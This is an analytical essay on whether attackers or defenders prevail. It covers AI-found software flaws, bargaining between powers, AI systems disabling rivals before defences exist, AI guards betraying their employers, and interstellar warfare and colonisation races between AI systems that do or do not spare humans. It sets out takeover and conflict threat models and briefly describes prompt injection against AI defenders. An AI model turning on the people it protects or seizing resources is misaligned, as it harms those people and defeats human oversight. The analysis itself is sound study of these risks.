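Most of the recent evidence comes from computer security. In a contest held by DARPA, a research agency of the US military, AI systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that they found 77% of the flaws and patched 61%. IBM's *The front of the cyber kill chain just moved* says they found 54 of 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The gap between finding and patching is much wider outside the contest. According to Futurum's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, developers had patched only 75 of 530 flaws that the AI company Anthropic had reported to them. Users then have to install the patches. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an industry survey in which the median time to finish doing so rose from 32 days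 to 43.

Attackers can exploit a flaw within days of its publication. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes one, found by an AI research agent, that attackers were using within four days. The article also reports Google's count of 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate. In November 2026, Google also reported an AI system that worked around the clock with no human involved. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the system compared website software before and after each security update to see what the update had fixed, then attacked sites still running the old version.

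Serious harm has not risen as fast as one might expect from these numbers. Attackers are known to have used only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. An article on Lawfare finds little evidence that automation makes capable states' hacking operations more effective, as opposed to faster and cheaper. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI attackers against AI defenders in live contests where the defenders also had to keep their services running, and found no significant difference between the two sides.

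Some evidence also hints at the turning point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in the 178,000 lines of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Earlier AI tools had found more. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this pattern for a program with almost no flaws left, although a poor search would give the same result. Mythos was not a weak attacker in general, since it completed a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three for an earlier version.

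Some attacks remain very cheap. Attackers can hide new flaws in software by submitting them as helpful fixes. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research estimating that this costs about a thousandth of what defenders pay to catch the flaws. At that ratio (k = 0.001), no amount of spending reaches the deterrence threshold. A software project could refuse contributions from strangers, but it would lose honest contributions too.

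Speed may matter more than cost. In the *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) model, attacks stay under control only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders both discover and patch flaws. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defence, but the number of attacks goes from limited to unlimited because discovery becomes the slowest step. So an equal boost to both sides can still favour attackers.

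The balance between attack and defence also depends on the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes organisations with old software and few security staff that struggle to adopt even existing defences. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will have an opening while defenders are slow to adopt AI, but that defenders will have the advantage in the long run. It predicts that the largest organisations will gain most because they have the most data to train on. That would help a large human-sparing system more than a person or town trying to protect its own property.

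With drones, a weaker holder's chances depend on what it is trying to protect. In Ukraine, cheap drones have destroyed far more expensive tanks, but they have also made open ground so dangerous to cross that the front moved only slowly through 2025. k is therefore low for the owner of a tank and high for soldiers holding a trench. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected larger swarms to help attackers at first, but thought defenders might eventually catch up because a drone, unlike an interceptor missile, can hover, coordinate with others and stop several attackers in turn.

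The arguments about biology are less quantitative, and they suggest worse prospects for people. The Course Correct reports that biosecurity specialists often say the field currently favours offence, though vaccines and treatments that everyone could get quickly would help defenders. An AI system that no longer needed human labour would not share human attackers' worries about catching the disease or having a rival copy the weapon. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* describes a hypothetical system that makes the air unbreathable, which would do the system little harm but force people to live in sealed buildings. In such a conflict, k could be far below 1 for people even if it were high for machines trying to protect them.

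### Why rivals might settle

The bargaining model of war starts from the observation that even a successful attack destroys things the two sides could have shared. Suppose two powers both claim 100 units, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning all of them in a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger power can then expect 50 units on average from war, and the weaker 30. Any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 is better for both.

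A weak holder gets a poorer deal. Suppose it owns 100 units and keeps 10 of them in defence, so the defended fraction d is 0.1, and an attacker must use up k = 3 units to overcome each unit of defence. Conquest would use up 30 units and bring in 100, so the attacker should accept any tribute above 70. The holder might then keep up to 30 units, a fraction kd of its holding. Partial deterrence preserves this part as long as the attacker prefers a deal to a fight and then sticks to the deal.

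The attacker may well break the deal. Once it has its 70 units, it can demand 70% of what remains, and after three such rounds the holder is down to 2.7 units. Assadi describes the same problem between more equal powers: a country that gains 60% of a disputed territory by agreement may use its new strength to ask for the rest. The parties could each deposit a large sum that they would forfeit if they broke the deal, or they could build a machine together to enforce it. But each would have to trust the other's engineering. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but let a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

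Bargaining also fails when the two sides disagree about who would win. They can't always resolve the disagreement by revealing their strength, since a country that showed where it kept its missiles would make them easier to destroy. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects both problems to be severe between people and AI systems. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and they may rise so fast that a deal that is fair this year would be unfair the next. Human armies have sometimes limited their wars by sparing each other's cities and civilians, but AI systems may have neither, so the two sides would have less to base such limits on.

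Goldstein adds that the model stops applying when one side is vastly stronger. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can't do them much harm. In the tribute example, the ants' kd would be close to zero, and so would the share they could bargain for.

### Defences that come too late

All these calculations assume that the defences already exist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study what happens when one AI system becomes dangerous before the others are ready. The second system begins its development some time after the first, which is the lag. The first system can disable it if

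attack time < lag + defence time

where the two times are how long each system needs to prepare once it is capable of doing so. Read in days, one of their examples has an attack that takes 100 days, a defence that takes 50 and a lag of 51. The defence is ready on day 101, one day too late, even though it took half as long as the attack. If both systems had fewer resources, so that all preparation took half as long again, the attack would be ready on day 150 and the defence on day 126, and both systems would survive.

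Someone who expects a lag of months and preparations that take days should think the first system is very likely to win. With one such set of guesses, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a probability of at least 92%. Their model has only two systems and one round, with no bargaining and no partly successful attacks. In a version where the systems weigh the risks, the leader may hold back if failure would mean retaliation or the loss of valuable trade. More rivals should help, since the gaps between them would be smaller and more of them could punish a failed attack. People could also shorten the defence time by finding and fixing weaknesses before any system can exploit them.

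### Who does the defending?

People could hardly run defences against advanced AI systems by themselves, so they would need AI defenders. A guard that turns on its employer is already inside the defences, so for that guard k is practically zero. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected the Roman emperor, murdered one emperor and auctioned the throne to the next. A high k therefore helps people only if their AI defenders keep protecting them even when taking the property for themselves would be more profitable.

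Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see an advantage here in having many AI systems. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a large population would almost certainly include some allies, about a tenth of the total, whereas a single dominant system would have only a 10% chance of being one. If those allies held a tenth of all resources and put a tenth of that into defence, they would need a k above 10 to deter attack and above 90 to withstand everyone else at once. But this assumes that each system's values are independent of the others'. If companies train their systems by similar methods, nearly all of them might turn out to be allies, or nearly none, and having many systems would then add little safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could die as bystanders in wars between AI systems, even if many of the systems were allies.

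Rivals might also subvert a loyal defender. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* notes that AI defences are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the system obeys as if it were an instruction from its owner. A trick that works on one copy of an AI defender is likely to work on all of them, whereas human guards have to be bribed one at a time.

Even a loyal and secure defender would have to spend more on defense than its rivals. Every system has to protect its own chips and power stations, so that spending puts none of them at a disadvantage. Only a system that spares humans also has to protect farms, reservoirs and the air, and the fewer resources it takes to attack people, the more this protection requires. If the extra protection took some fraction of the system's growth, the system would fall behind rivals that don't protect people as fast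 as if it had spent that fraction directly on people.

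## Would distant settlements in space be safe from attack?

The sea protected some islanders for thousands of years, and distances in space are far greater. A light year is about 9.5 trillion km. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away. If attacking across such distances required enough resources, a system that spared humans and was far from its rivals could keep its holdings while devoting only a small part of them to defence.

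Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, published one of the few detailed studies of this question in November 2025, and Rob Wiblin later presented it in a video for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Millidge imagines a war between two equally strong civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda. Each uses the energy of every star in its galaxy and has invented everything useful, but neither can travel faster than light. The two galaxies are unusually close together, which favours the attacker. Even so, Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain if the defender had prepared.

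### Lasers and old information

A laser gives no warning, because nothing can outrun its light, but the attacker has to aim with old information. An attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a beam fired today would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but anything with an engine could have changed course by then.

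Millidge assumes the attacker has a beam of 10^35 watts, roughly 1% of the light of a galaxy like ours. Breaking Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules. Wiblin says the beam would do this in a few microseconds, but at that power it would take about a millisecond, though the difference wouldn't affect whether anyone on Earth survived.

A second error looks more serious. Light spreads as it travels, and a wider mirror keeps the beam narrower. The radius of the spot at the far end is

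r = 1.22 λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror. Millidge describes mirrors thousands of kilometres wide that focus light on a region a few hundred kilometres across. For near-infrared light (λ = 10^−6 m) and a spot with a radius of 300 km, the formula gives a mirror about 10^11 m wide, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, drew attention to the problem, though its own figure of 10^14 to 10^15 m is far too large for a spot of that size.

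An attacker could destroy a planet without focusing its light on such a small spot. Suppose it points many mirrors at Earth, each 1,000 km wide, with a combined power of 10^35 watts. Each beam would spread to a radius of about 29 million km by the time it arrived, so nearly all the light would miss. The light that hit would still be almost 30 billion times as bright as sunlight, and it would deliver enough energy to break up the planet in about six hours. The wide beam would also make aiming easier, since the attacker could be wrong about the Sun's position by millions of kilometres.

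Moving targets are much safer, although a slight change of course isn't enough. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second would, after five million years, be about a thousand times the Earth–Sun distance from where the attacker expected it. If the attacker spread its beam over that whole region, the light would still be about 900 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. A change of one kilometre per second, which today's rockets can manage, would expand the region to about 17 light years in radius, and the same beam spread over it would be a thousandth as bright as sunlight on Earth. The claim about lasers therefore still holds after the corrections, for settlements that move fast enough.

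### Projectiles that can steer

To hit a moving target, an attacker needs a weapon that can locate it on the way. Projectiles launched at 90% of the speed of light could carry sensors, survey the defender's galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of flight, and steer towards whatever they found. They wouldn't need explosives, because a gram of matter at that speed carries about as much energy as 28,000 tonnes of TNT, nearly twice that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

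The defender gets some warning, because the light from the launch arrives first. At 90% of light speed the projectile takes 2.78 million years and the light 2.5 million, so a defender who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare. At 99% it would have about 25,000 years. If it first noticed the slower projectile 1,000 light years away, it would have a little over a century.

Wiblin stresses that the defender only has to push the projectile off course, not destroy it. A rough calculation supports this. A one-tonne projectile at 90% of light speed carries about 1.2 × 10^20 joules. From one light hour away, it would reach its target in about 4,000 seconds, so a sideways speed of 25 metres per second would make it miss by 100 km. A laser shining from the side could supply that push with light pressure alone. Even though this method is very inefficient, it would take only about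 1.7 × 10^13 joules, so the attacker would have used about seven million times as much energy as the defender.

That ratio is the best case for defence, because it counts only the light that hits. The projectile could also steer back on course, so the defender would have to burn out its engine or blind its sensors as well. The defender has less time than the distances suggest, because the projectile follows close behind its own light. For lasers at the target to reach it one light hour away, the defender must first see it about 19 light hours away, more than four times Neptune's distance from the Sun. Sensors and lasers stationed further out would help.

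### Fleets that have to stop

To conquer a settlement, an invader has to arrive and stay. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's argument that invaders are weakest when they arrive, because their ships have to slow down and must carry the fuel for that all the way from home.

Wiblin's claim that the equipment for slowing down would be about as heavy as the equipment for speeding up is far too optimistic for a rocket. By the relativistic rocket equation, a ship braking from 90% of light speed with a very good fusion engine, whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed, needs about 2.5 million tonnes at the start of braking for each tonne that arrives. Nearly all of that is fuel. Braking from half the speed of light needs 243 tonnes for each tonne that arrives. A ship could brake without carrying fuel by using a magnetic sail,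 which drags against the thin gas between the stars, but the drag would make it glow.

An invading fleet would have to brake by pointing its exhaust at its destination, and Millidge expects the defenders to see the burn for thousands of years. The invaders would then have to build an industry from nothing in a galaxy where the defenders had long since claimed the accessible resources. Millidge thinks fleets would be useful only late in a war, after lasers and projectiles had broken the defences. The invaders might then be small self-replicating probes that settled in the ruins and fought from inside the galaxy, where their information would be hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions.

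### What preparation costs

In Millidge's account, a prepared defender lives away from stars. It extracts their hydrogen and distributes it among billions of habitats, which burn it in fusion reactors and change course at random. It places telescopes far outside the galaxy and scatters dust along the likely approaches, so that incoming projectiles light up when they hit it. It also hides enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, which would make a first strike less attractive but wouldn't stop it.

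These defences make the defender less productive. Millidge accepts that fusion in scattered habitats would use energy less efficiently than collectors around a star, and that a mind spread over a wide region would think more slowly because its parts would have to wait for each other's signals. One commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered this a major objection. If the most efficient structures are too big to dodge attacks, a safe settlement has to give them up, so defence reduces its output by much more than building lasers and telescopes would alone.

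Like other defence spending, dispersal puts no system at a disadvantage if they all have to disperse. But systems that considered themselves safe could stay concentrated and grow faster, and long periods without attacks would encourage this. A human-sparing system would have a further difficulty if the people it supported wanted to live on a planet, because a planet can't move out of the way of an attack.

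### Doubts about the conclusion

Millidge's argument depends heavily on the two galaxies being equally strong. An attacker that owned a thousand galaxies could send a thousand times as many projectiles, and might not care if it lost most of them. The same applies within a galaxy. A system that owned one star among a hundred billion might take more resources to conquer than it was worth, but it could hardly outlast all the others combined.

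Attackers can also overwhelm a defence with many objects, even if each defensive shot uses few resources. A one-tonne projectile could break up near its target into a million one-gram pieces, using almost no extra resources. Deflecting them would take the same total push, but the defender would have to find and hit a million objects within minutes. Attackers could also send the projectiles cold and dark, so that defenders saw them late or never. Millidge expects defenders to win this contest, because a fast object passing through the gas at a galaxy's edge would be hard to hide, but nobody has worked out how small or cold a projectile would have to be to get through.

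In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) expressed surprise at how many people were confident that defence would dominate in space. If they are wrong, a small defence won't protect anyone from pure expanders, and everybody else will have to join an arms race with them. Ordinary rivals might agree to disarm because both would rather spend the money on something else, but Carlsmith's pure expanders enjoy building weapons, so the others would have nothing to offer them in exchange for disarming.

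The commenter who raised the problem of large structures still put the chance of defence dominance in space at about 80%, and estimated that letting pure expanders compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. The second estimate assumes that pure expanders would take roughly everything if defence failed and nothing if it held. The commenter gave two reasons for the 80% figure: things in space are far apart, and whoever reaches a place first can defend it with a small fraction of the resources it yields. The figure is an informed guess, with no record of space wars to check it against.

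Another commenter doubted that distance would help so much, because two civilisations might be in conflict even if no signal could ever pass between them. In this view, each can predict the other's reasoning and might, for instance, commit to destroying things the other values unless the other does what it wants. The first commenter answered that the 80% covered only ordinary fighting over resources. Such a conflict could matter to agents that care about what happens beyond their reach, but it would not transfer any stars from weak owners to strong ones.

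Defence dominance is also a claim about theft, but an attacker might want only to destroy. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that destructive power has always exceeded defensive power, and notes that nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour. The most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. JordanStone guesses that there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is physically possible, and the commenter with the 80% estimate gave a chance of around 40% that anybody could cause it. JordanStone is also certain that self-replicating weapons are possible, and gives a 75% chance that they could end a galactic civilisation.

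More settlements would mean more chances for someone to use such a weapon. If a million independent settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance of using one in a given millennium, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Distance makes this harder to prevent, because no one can police a settlement thousands of light years away. Most competitors would have no motive to destroy everything, including themselves, so the danger comes more from rare fanatics and accidents than from the competitive pressure that removes slack. But such a weapon could still destroy a human share that was safe from theft.

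### Shorter distances

Millidge thinks attack and defence would be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars than between galaxies, though the defender would keep a small advantage. The table shows why, using the formulas above and treating a target as moving if it changes its speed by one kilometre per second.

| Distance between the two sides | Age of the attacker's information when its laser arrives | How far a moving target has strayed by then | Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | Mirror needed to focus a laser on Earth |
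|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring galaxy (2.5 million light years) | 5 million years | 17 light years | 280,000 years | 4.5 million km |
| Neighbouring star (4.2 light years) | 8.5 years | 270 million km | 6 months | 8 km |
| Within the solar system (150 million km) | 17 minutes | 1,000 km | 55 seconds | 3 cm |

Between neighbouring stars, moving habitats still have some protection. If an attacker used the whole output of a star like the Sun to power a laser, and spread the beam over the area where a habitat might be, a disc 270 million km in radius, the light would be only about a quarter brighter than sunlight on Earth. An attacker with many stars could do more damage. Planets have no such protection. Focused on Earth, the same laser could deliver enough energy to break the planet up in about three days, and would kill everything on the surface long before that.

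Inside the solar system, the delay almost disappears. An attacker with even a small part of the Sun's output could cover everywhere a habitat might have reached in 17 minutes. Slower weapons would work too. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter's point that Earth's strong gravity speeds up any rock thrown at it. An object falling to Earth from far away hits the top of the atmosphere at 11 km per second or more, compared with 5 on Mars, so each kilogram carries about five times as much energy.

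Nautilus suggests that fear of retaliation would keep the peace between human colonies, because a hole in a dome could kill thousands of people on any side. That fear would restrain AI systems less, because they don't need air and can keep copies of themselves in many places. A war that killed everyone on Earth might destroy only some of their equipment.

An AI system might also win the solar system without fighting. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could claim the Sun's energy, about a billion times what reaches Earth, and so become permanently stronger than everyone else. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one commenter guessed that growth on Earth alone could put one party decisively ahead. Another participant doubted that anyone's dominance would be permanent, given radiation and the difficulty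 of sending power between planets. But if one party got a billion times as much energy as the rest, no plausible advantage for defenders would offset that.

Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in orbit around Earth. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that attackers do, because satellites can't hide, can't dig in and are far from their supplies. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, adds that better weapons, tracking and transport also help attackers. But Townsend (2020) expects the balance to shift towards defence as more constellations of satellites go up, presumably because destroying one satellite out of thousands achieves little. The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* also rejects the common view that attack is the stronger form of war in space.

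Kleitz's reasons for favouring attack fit Millidge's case surprisingly well, because empty space protects defenders who can move through it with everything they need. In a war between galaxies, the defender fights near its own factories and can hide among billions of moving habitats, while the attacker is far from its supplies. A satellite's owner has neither advantage, since the satellite is small, follows a path that anyone can calculate, and may be no closer to its owner's bases than to the enemy's.

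### The first centuries of expansion

For the first centuries after AI systems begin to leave Earth, nearly all people will probably still live on it, and their most powerful neighbours will be minutes or hours away at the speed of light. People on Earth will therefore get almost none of the protection that Millidge describes. Wiblin makes a similar point about hostile aliens, and expects that within 1,000 years people could put backups of civilisation into random orbits around the Sun. Those backups would help against an attacker in another galaxy, but very little against an AI system with collectors near the Sun, which could see such a habitat and hit it within the hour.

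Distance could protect human-sparing systems far better if they settle around other stars. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if star systems are easy enough to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, and that sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Human-sparing systems that settled 5% of the stars might then still hold 5% a billion years later, even if supporting people made them less efficient than their neighbours. Forethought also notes that past periods of strong defence, such as those of castles and trenches, ended when somebody invented a way around the defences. Its hope for a lasting balance depends on there being nothing important left to invent, and the first settlers would still be some way from that point.

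Resources around other stars would not automatically protect people on Earth. A human-sparing system 4.2 light years away would learn of an attack on Earth more than four years after it happened, and its laser fire would take more than four years to arrive. It could still deter an attack, since the positions of an attacker's collectors around the Sun would be almost as predictable as Earth's. But the attacker would have to believe the threat, even though carrying it out could not save anyone already dead and might kill any survivors.

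The resources in the human share that go toward what people value could therefore become secure long before those that keep living people fed and safe. To protect the resources they live on, people would depend on agreements, on loyal AI defenders nearby, or on rivals not wanting what they had. The amount available for what people value would depend on how many stars human-sparing systems reached before lean ones did.

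## Does the speed of light ease competition or start a race for the frontier?

The speed of light limits growth as well as attack. Within t years of the first departures, nobody can reach anything more than t light years away, so the volume within reach is at most

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

where c is the speed of light. A population that copies itself freely grows exponentially, and an exponential always overtakes a cube. The reachable volume grows by a fraction 3/t each year, which is 3% in year 100, 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.0003% in year one million. The Sun's neighbourhood has about one star for every 250 cubic light years, so a century of travel at nearly light speed brings roughly 17,000 stars within reach. AI systems that doubled in number every year would multiply by 10^30 in the same century.

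Space therefore offers no lasting escape from a Malthusian condition unless the population grows very slowly. The speed limit makes resources scarcer behind the frontier, the outer edge of settlement where unclaimed resources go to whoever arrives first. It also limits how far a rich rival can pull ahead. If a small system's probes already travel at 99% of light speed, a rival a thousand times richer can send probes only about 1% faster.

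How much that 1% matters depends on what the loser gets. Under the growth formulas used earlier, a small disadvantage led at first to a small loss of share, but on a frontier, the system that arrives second may get nothing.

### Hanson's wildfire

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such a race, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In the model, colonists launch "seeds", craft that land at an "oasis" such as a star, build a colony from what they find there and launch more seeds. Craft moving at a large fraction of light speed are hard to police, so nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, and the first seed to land at one gets it.

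Suppose that each seed flies a distance x, and that T is the time from one landing to the next. Then

T = s + δ + x/v

where s is how long the colony grows before launching, δ is the time a seed takes to stop and v is its speed. After growing for a time s, a colony has resources R(s). If a launching facility costs F and each seed costs C, it can launch N = (R(s) − F)/C seeds. If one seed in A survives the flight, the colony leaves N/A surviving descendants on average. At the leading edge, where nearly every oasis is still empty, the colonists who remain are those whose strategy solves

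maximise x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

The leading colonists advance as fast as they can while leaving at least one surviving seed per colony. If a strategy left two survivors, a few colonists could give up the second for more speed, for instance by launching earlier, and their descendants would form a new leading edge further out. This continues until only one seed per colony survives on average, leaving no surplus to trade for speed.

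Some invented numbers illustrate what this would do to a human-sparing system. Suppose a lean colony grows for 50 years, then launches 100 seeds at half the speed of light towards oases 10 light years away, and one seed survives on average. Ignoring the time it takes to stop, the lineage advances 10 light years every 70 years. A colony that spends a tenth of its resources on people can launch only 90 seeds, so it leaves an average of 0.9 survivors and its lineage eventually dies out. If its resources grow by 10% a year, it can make up the difference by delaying each launch about 13 months. But after 63 generations it is a full generation behind the lean lineage, and its seeds arrive at oases that already have owners.

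The race also affects how colonists build their seeds. If the danger per light year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives, then one in a million seeds that are twice as tough will survive. Hanson therefore finds that a million of the tougher seeds are worth as much as a trillion plain ones, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

In this model, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they leave slow-growing oases alone and hurry after the leading edge. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the tree trunks. Resources that take a long time to exploit, which might include most of a star's mass, could survive the race. The model gives no estimate of the fraction burned, and its results are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, although the paper's title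 suggests enormous waste.

A slower wave of colonists could live on what the first one left. If it moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. Human-sparing systems might live this way, as long as nobody from the first wave had stayed to claim the trunks.

### Who stays behind

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson judged it more likely that somebody would stay. The chapter describes colonists near the frontier a million years from now, who have extremely advanced technology but live as close to subsistence as most wild animals do, because any luxury would slow them down. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants, which is a modest claim, though the forecast is often treated as the default.

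After a colony has launched its seeds, it can leave a few members behind with hardly any effect on the race. Hanson assumes that a developed oasis takes more resources to conquer than it yields, so those who stay can keep it and resettle empty oases nearby. Most settled space would then belong to the descendants of frontier colonists who had left somebody behind. Competition selects only weakly against leaving members behind, and it has little influence on what those members care about. A lineage that raced like all the others but left caretakers who spare humans at each stop might eventually hold a large part of the space behind the frontier.

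The chapter also suggests that rules for the frontier would have to be agreed and in force by about the time technology matures. While the economy around the Sun is still growing or innovating quickly, it can overtake colonists who leave early and punish them. Once technology matures and growth slows, it can no longer catch colonists who have a head start.

### How much would a promise to people slow a probe?

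A human-sparing system might race as fast as one that only expands. Its probes could carry instructions to expand like any others and to start creating what people value only when nothing was left to claim. They could even carry a single instruction to obey later messages from home.

Any probe that builds factories at its destination needs an AI, star maps and many technical plans. The extra instructions might add a billionth to this data and, since the data is only a small part of the probe's mass, might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time a pure expander's probe had travelled 10 billion light years, the probe carrying the extra instructions would be 0.01 light years behind. Light covers that distance in less than four days, so launching a week earlier would more than make up for it. Collisions with dust and the uneven spacing of stars would affect the result far more.

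The trillionth is a guess, but figures in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) support it. Armstrong and Sandberg propose a self-copying machine with a mass of 30 grams and note that DNA can store about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram. At that density, a gigabyte of instructions would add about 0.3 trillionths to the machine's mass. Its speed would fall by an even smaller fraction, because extra mass hardly slows a probe already close to light speed. At 99% of light speed, making a probe 1% heavier without changing its launch energy slows it by only 0.017%.

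Even a tiny loss of speed would decide a race that went on forever, but the reachable universe is finite. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing leaving Earth today can reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space in between is expanding too fast. About 20 billion galaxies are closer than that.

How much a slower system can reach first depends on how much speed it loses. Suppose that two systems start 10 light years apart and launch probes at the same moment, that the probes travel in straight lines at nearly light speed, and that luck plays no part. If one system is slower by a small fraction ε, it is first to reach everything inside a sphere with a radius of about 5/ε light years. The faster system gets everything outside that sphere.

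| Speed lost | Radius of the region the slower system reaches first | Its share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light years | Practically nothing (about 2 million stars) |
| One part in a million | 5 million light years | Less than a ten-billionth |
| One part in a billion | 5 billion light years | 3% |
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years, far beyond the reachable universe | 49.9% |

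The slower system would therefore get 3% with a loss of one part in a billion, and almost half with a loss of one part in a trillion. More distance between the starting points helps the slower system. At 1,000 light years apart, a loss of one part in a billion would still leave it with about 49%. If both systems started near the Sun, the payload would matter less than which system launched first.

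The instructions must also survive a very long journey. Suppose that a probe carries seven copies, that each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and that the probe uses the majority value for each bit. A bit then comes out wrong only if at least four copies are wrong at that position, which has a probability of about 4 × 10^−23. This protects the instructions from random damage, but not from a colony that redesigns its own seeds or reinterprets its orders to suit itself.

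The payload argument works only if the probes carry almost nothing for people and use no resources on them along the way. If a system feeds people during the race, its loss of speed or resources is measured in percent rather than trillionths. Whether systems would keep a promise to provide for people later is a separate problem. If they did, plenty of resources would remain, because half of the reachable volume lies in the outer fifth of its radius, and systems have little reason to burn resources for speed near the end of the race, when there is almost nowhere left to go.

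### How much would the race burn?

Near light speed, extra energy adds very little speed. The kinetic energy of a mass m is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed takes as much energy as six kilograms of matter contain. Reaching 99.9% takes as much as 21 kilograms contain, so the probe needs 3.5 times the energy to arrive 0.9% sooner. Many people who have thought about the race conclude that colonists would soon stop using more energy to go faster and that most resources would survive.

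The opposite view is that a small lead is worth a great deal when the winner takes everything. Over 10 billion light years, arriving 0.9% sooner means a lead of 90 million years. Rivals could also put resources into more probes, or into warships, instead of speed.

A simple contest shows how wasteful this could be. Suppose two systems each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total burned. If each values the two galaxies equally, each does best to burn a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of everything it has. They then split the new galaxy evenly, just as they would have if neither had burned anything. With ten equal rivals, the total burned rises to 90% of what the new galaxy is worth.

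If one of the two systems is a pure expander that cares only about new territory, it burns its entire half of the old galaxy. The other system's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which leaves it with 0.29 of the old galaxy and wins it 0.29 of the new one. The expander gets the other 0.71 of the new galaxy. The race destroys more than a third of the two galaxies' resources, but the second system still owns 45% of what remains.

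All of these results assume that burning more energy always wins more. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives physical reasons to doubt this. The thin gas between the stars hits a fast probe as a beam of protons. Sandberg estimates that this would heat a one-metre cube-shaped probe to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, though a long, thin probe might survive up to 99.995%. At these speeds, a single grain of dust can also destroy a small probe. Above some speed limit set by such hazards, using more energy brings no advantage.

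Colonists could reach the speed ceiling without using much fuel. Reachable resources grow with the cube of distance, so the radius a group must harvest to fuel its probes grows only with the cube root of γ. A γ of 100 million, far above anything a probe made of ordinary matter could survive, would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as a γ of 2 would. Sandberg concludes that a race for speed would use very little of the resources the racers could reach.

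Two rivals with the same top speed might still keep sending more probes to improve their odds of winning, and the contest model would then apply. Conflict, or the fear of losing resources later, might also lead colonists to use them too soon. Sandberg notes that computation could be far more efficient in the colder universe of the distant future, so using everything early could reduce the total amount of computation by a factor of 10^30, a much larger loss than the fuel.

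### The richer side usually wins

Sandberg's analysis is less encouraging for human-sparing systems that enter the race poorer than their rivals. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one gets everything, because it sends a slightly faster probe to each target its rival has chosen.

A modest difference in wealth is enough to lose the whole frontier. Suppose that supporting people while the economy was small has left one system 10% poorer than its rival, as in an earlier example, and that both send the same number of identical probes. If the rival's probes travel at 99% of light speed, the poorer system's travel at 98.8% and arrive about two million years later for every billion light years. The 10% loss looked tolerable when growth decided shares, but now it means the rival reaches everything first. A speed ceiling would help here too. If dust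 limited everyone to 98%, both systems could reach that speed and the difference in wealth would matter much less.

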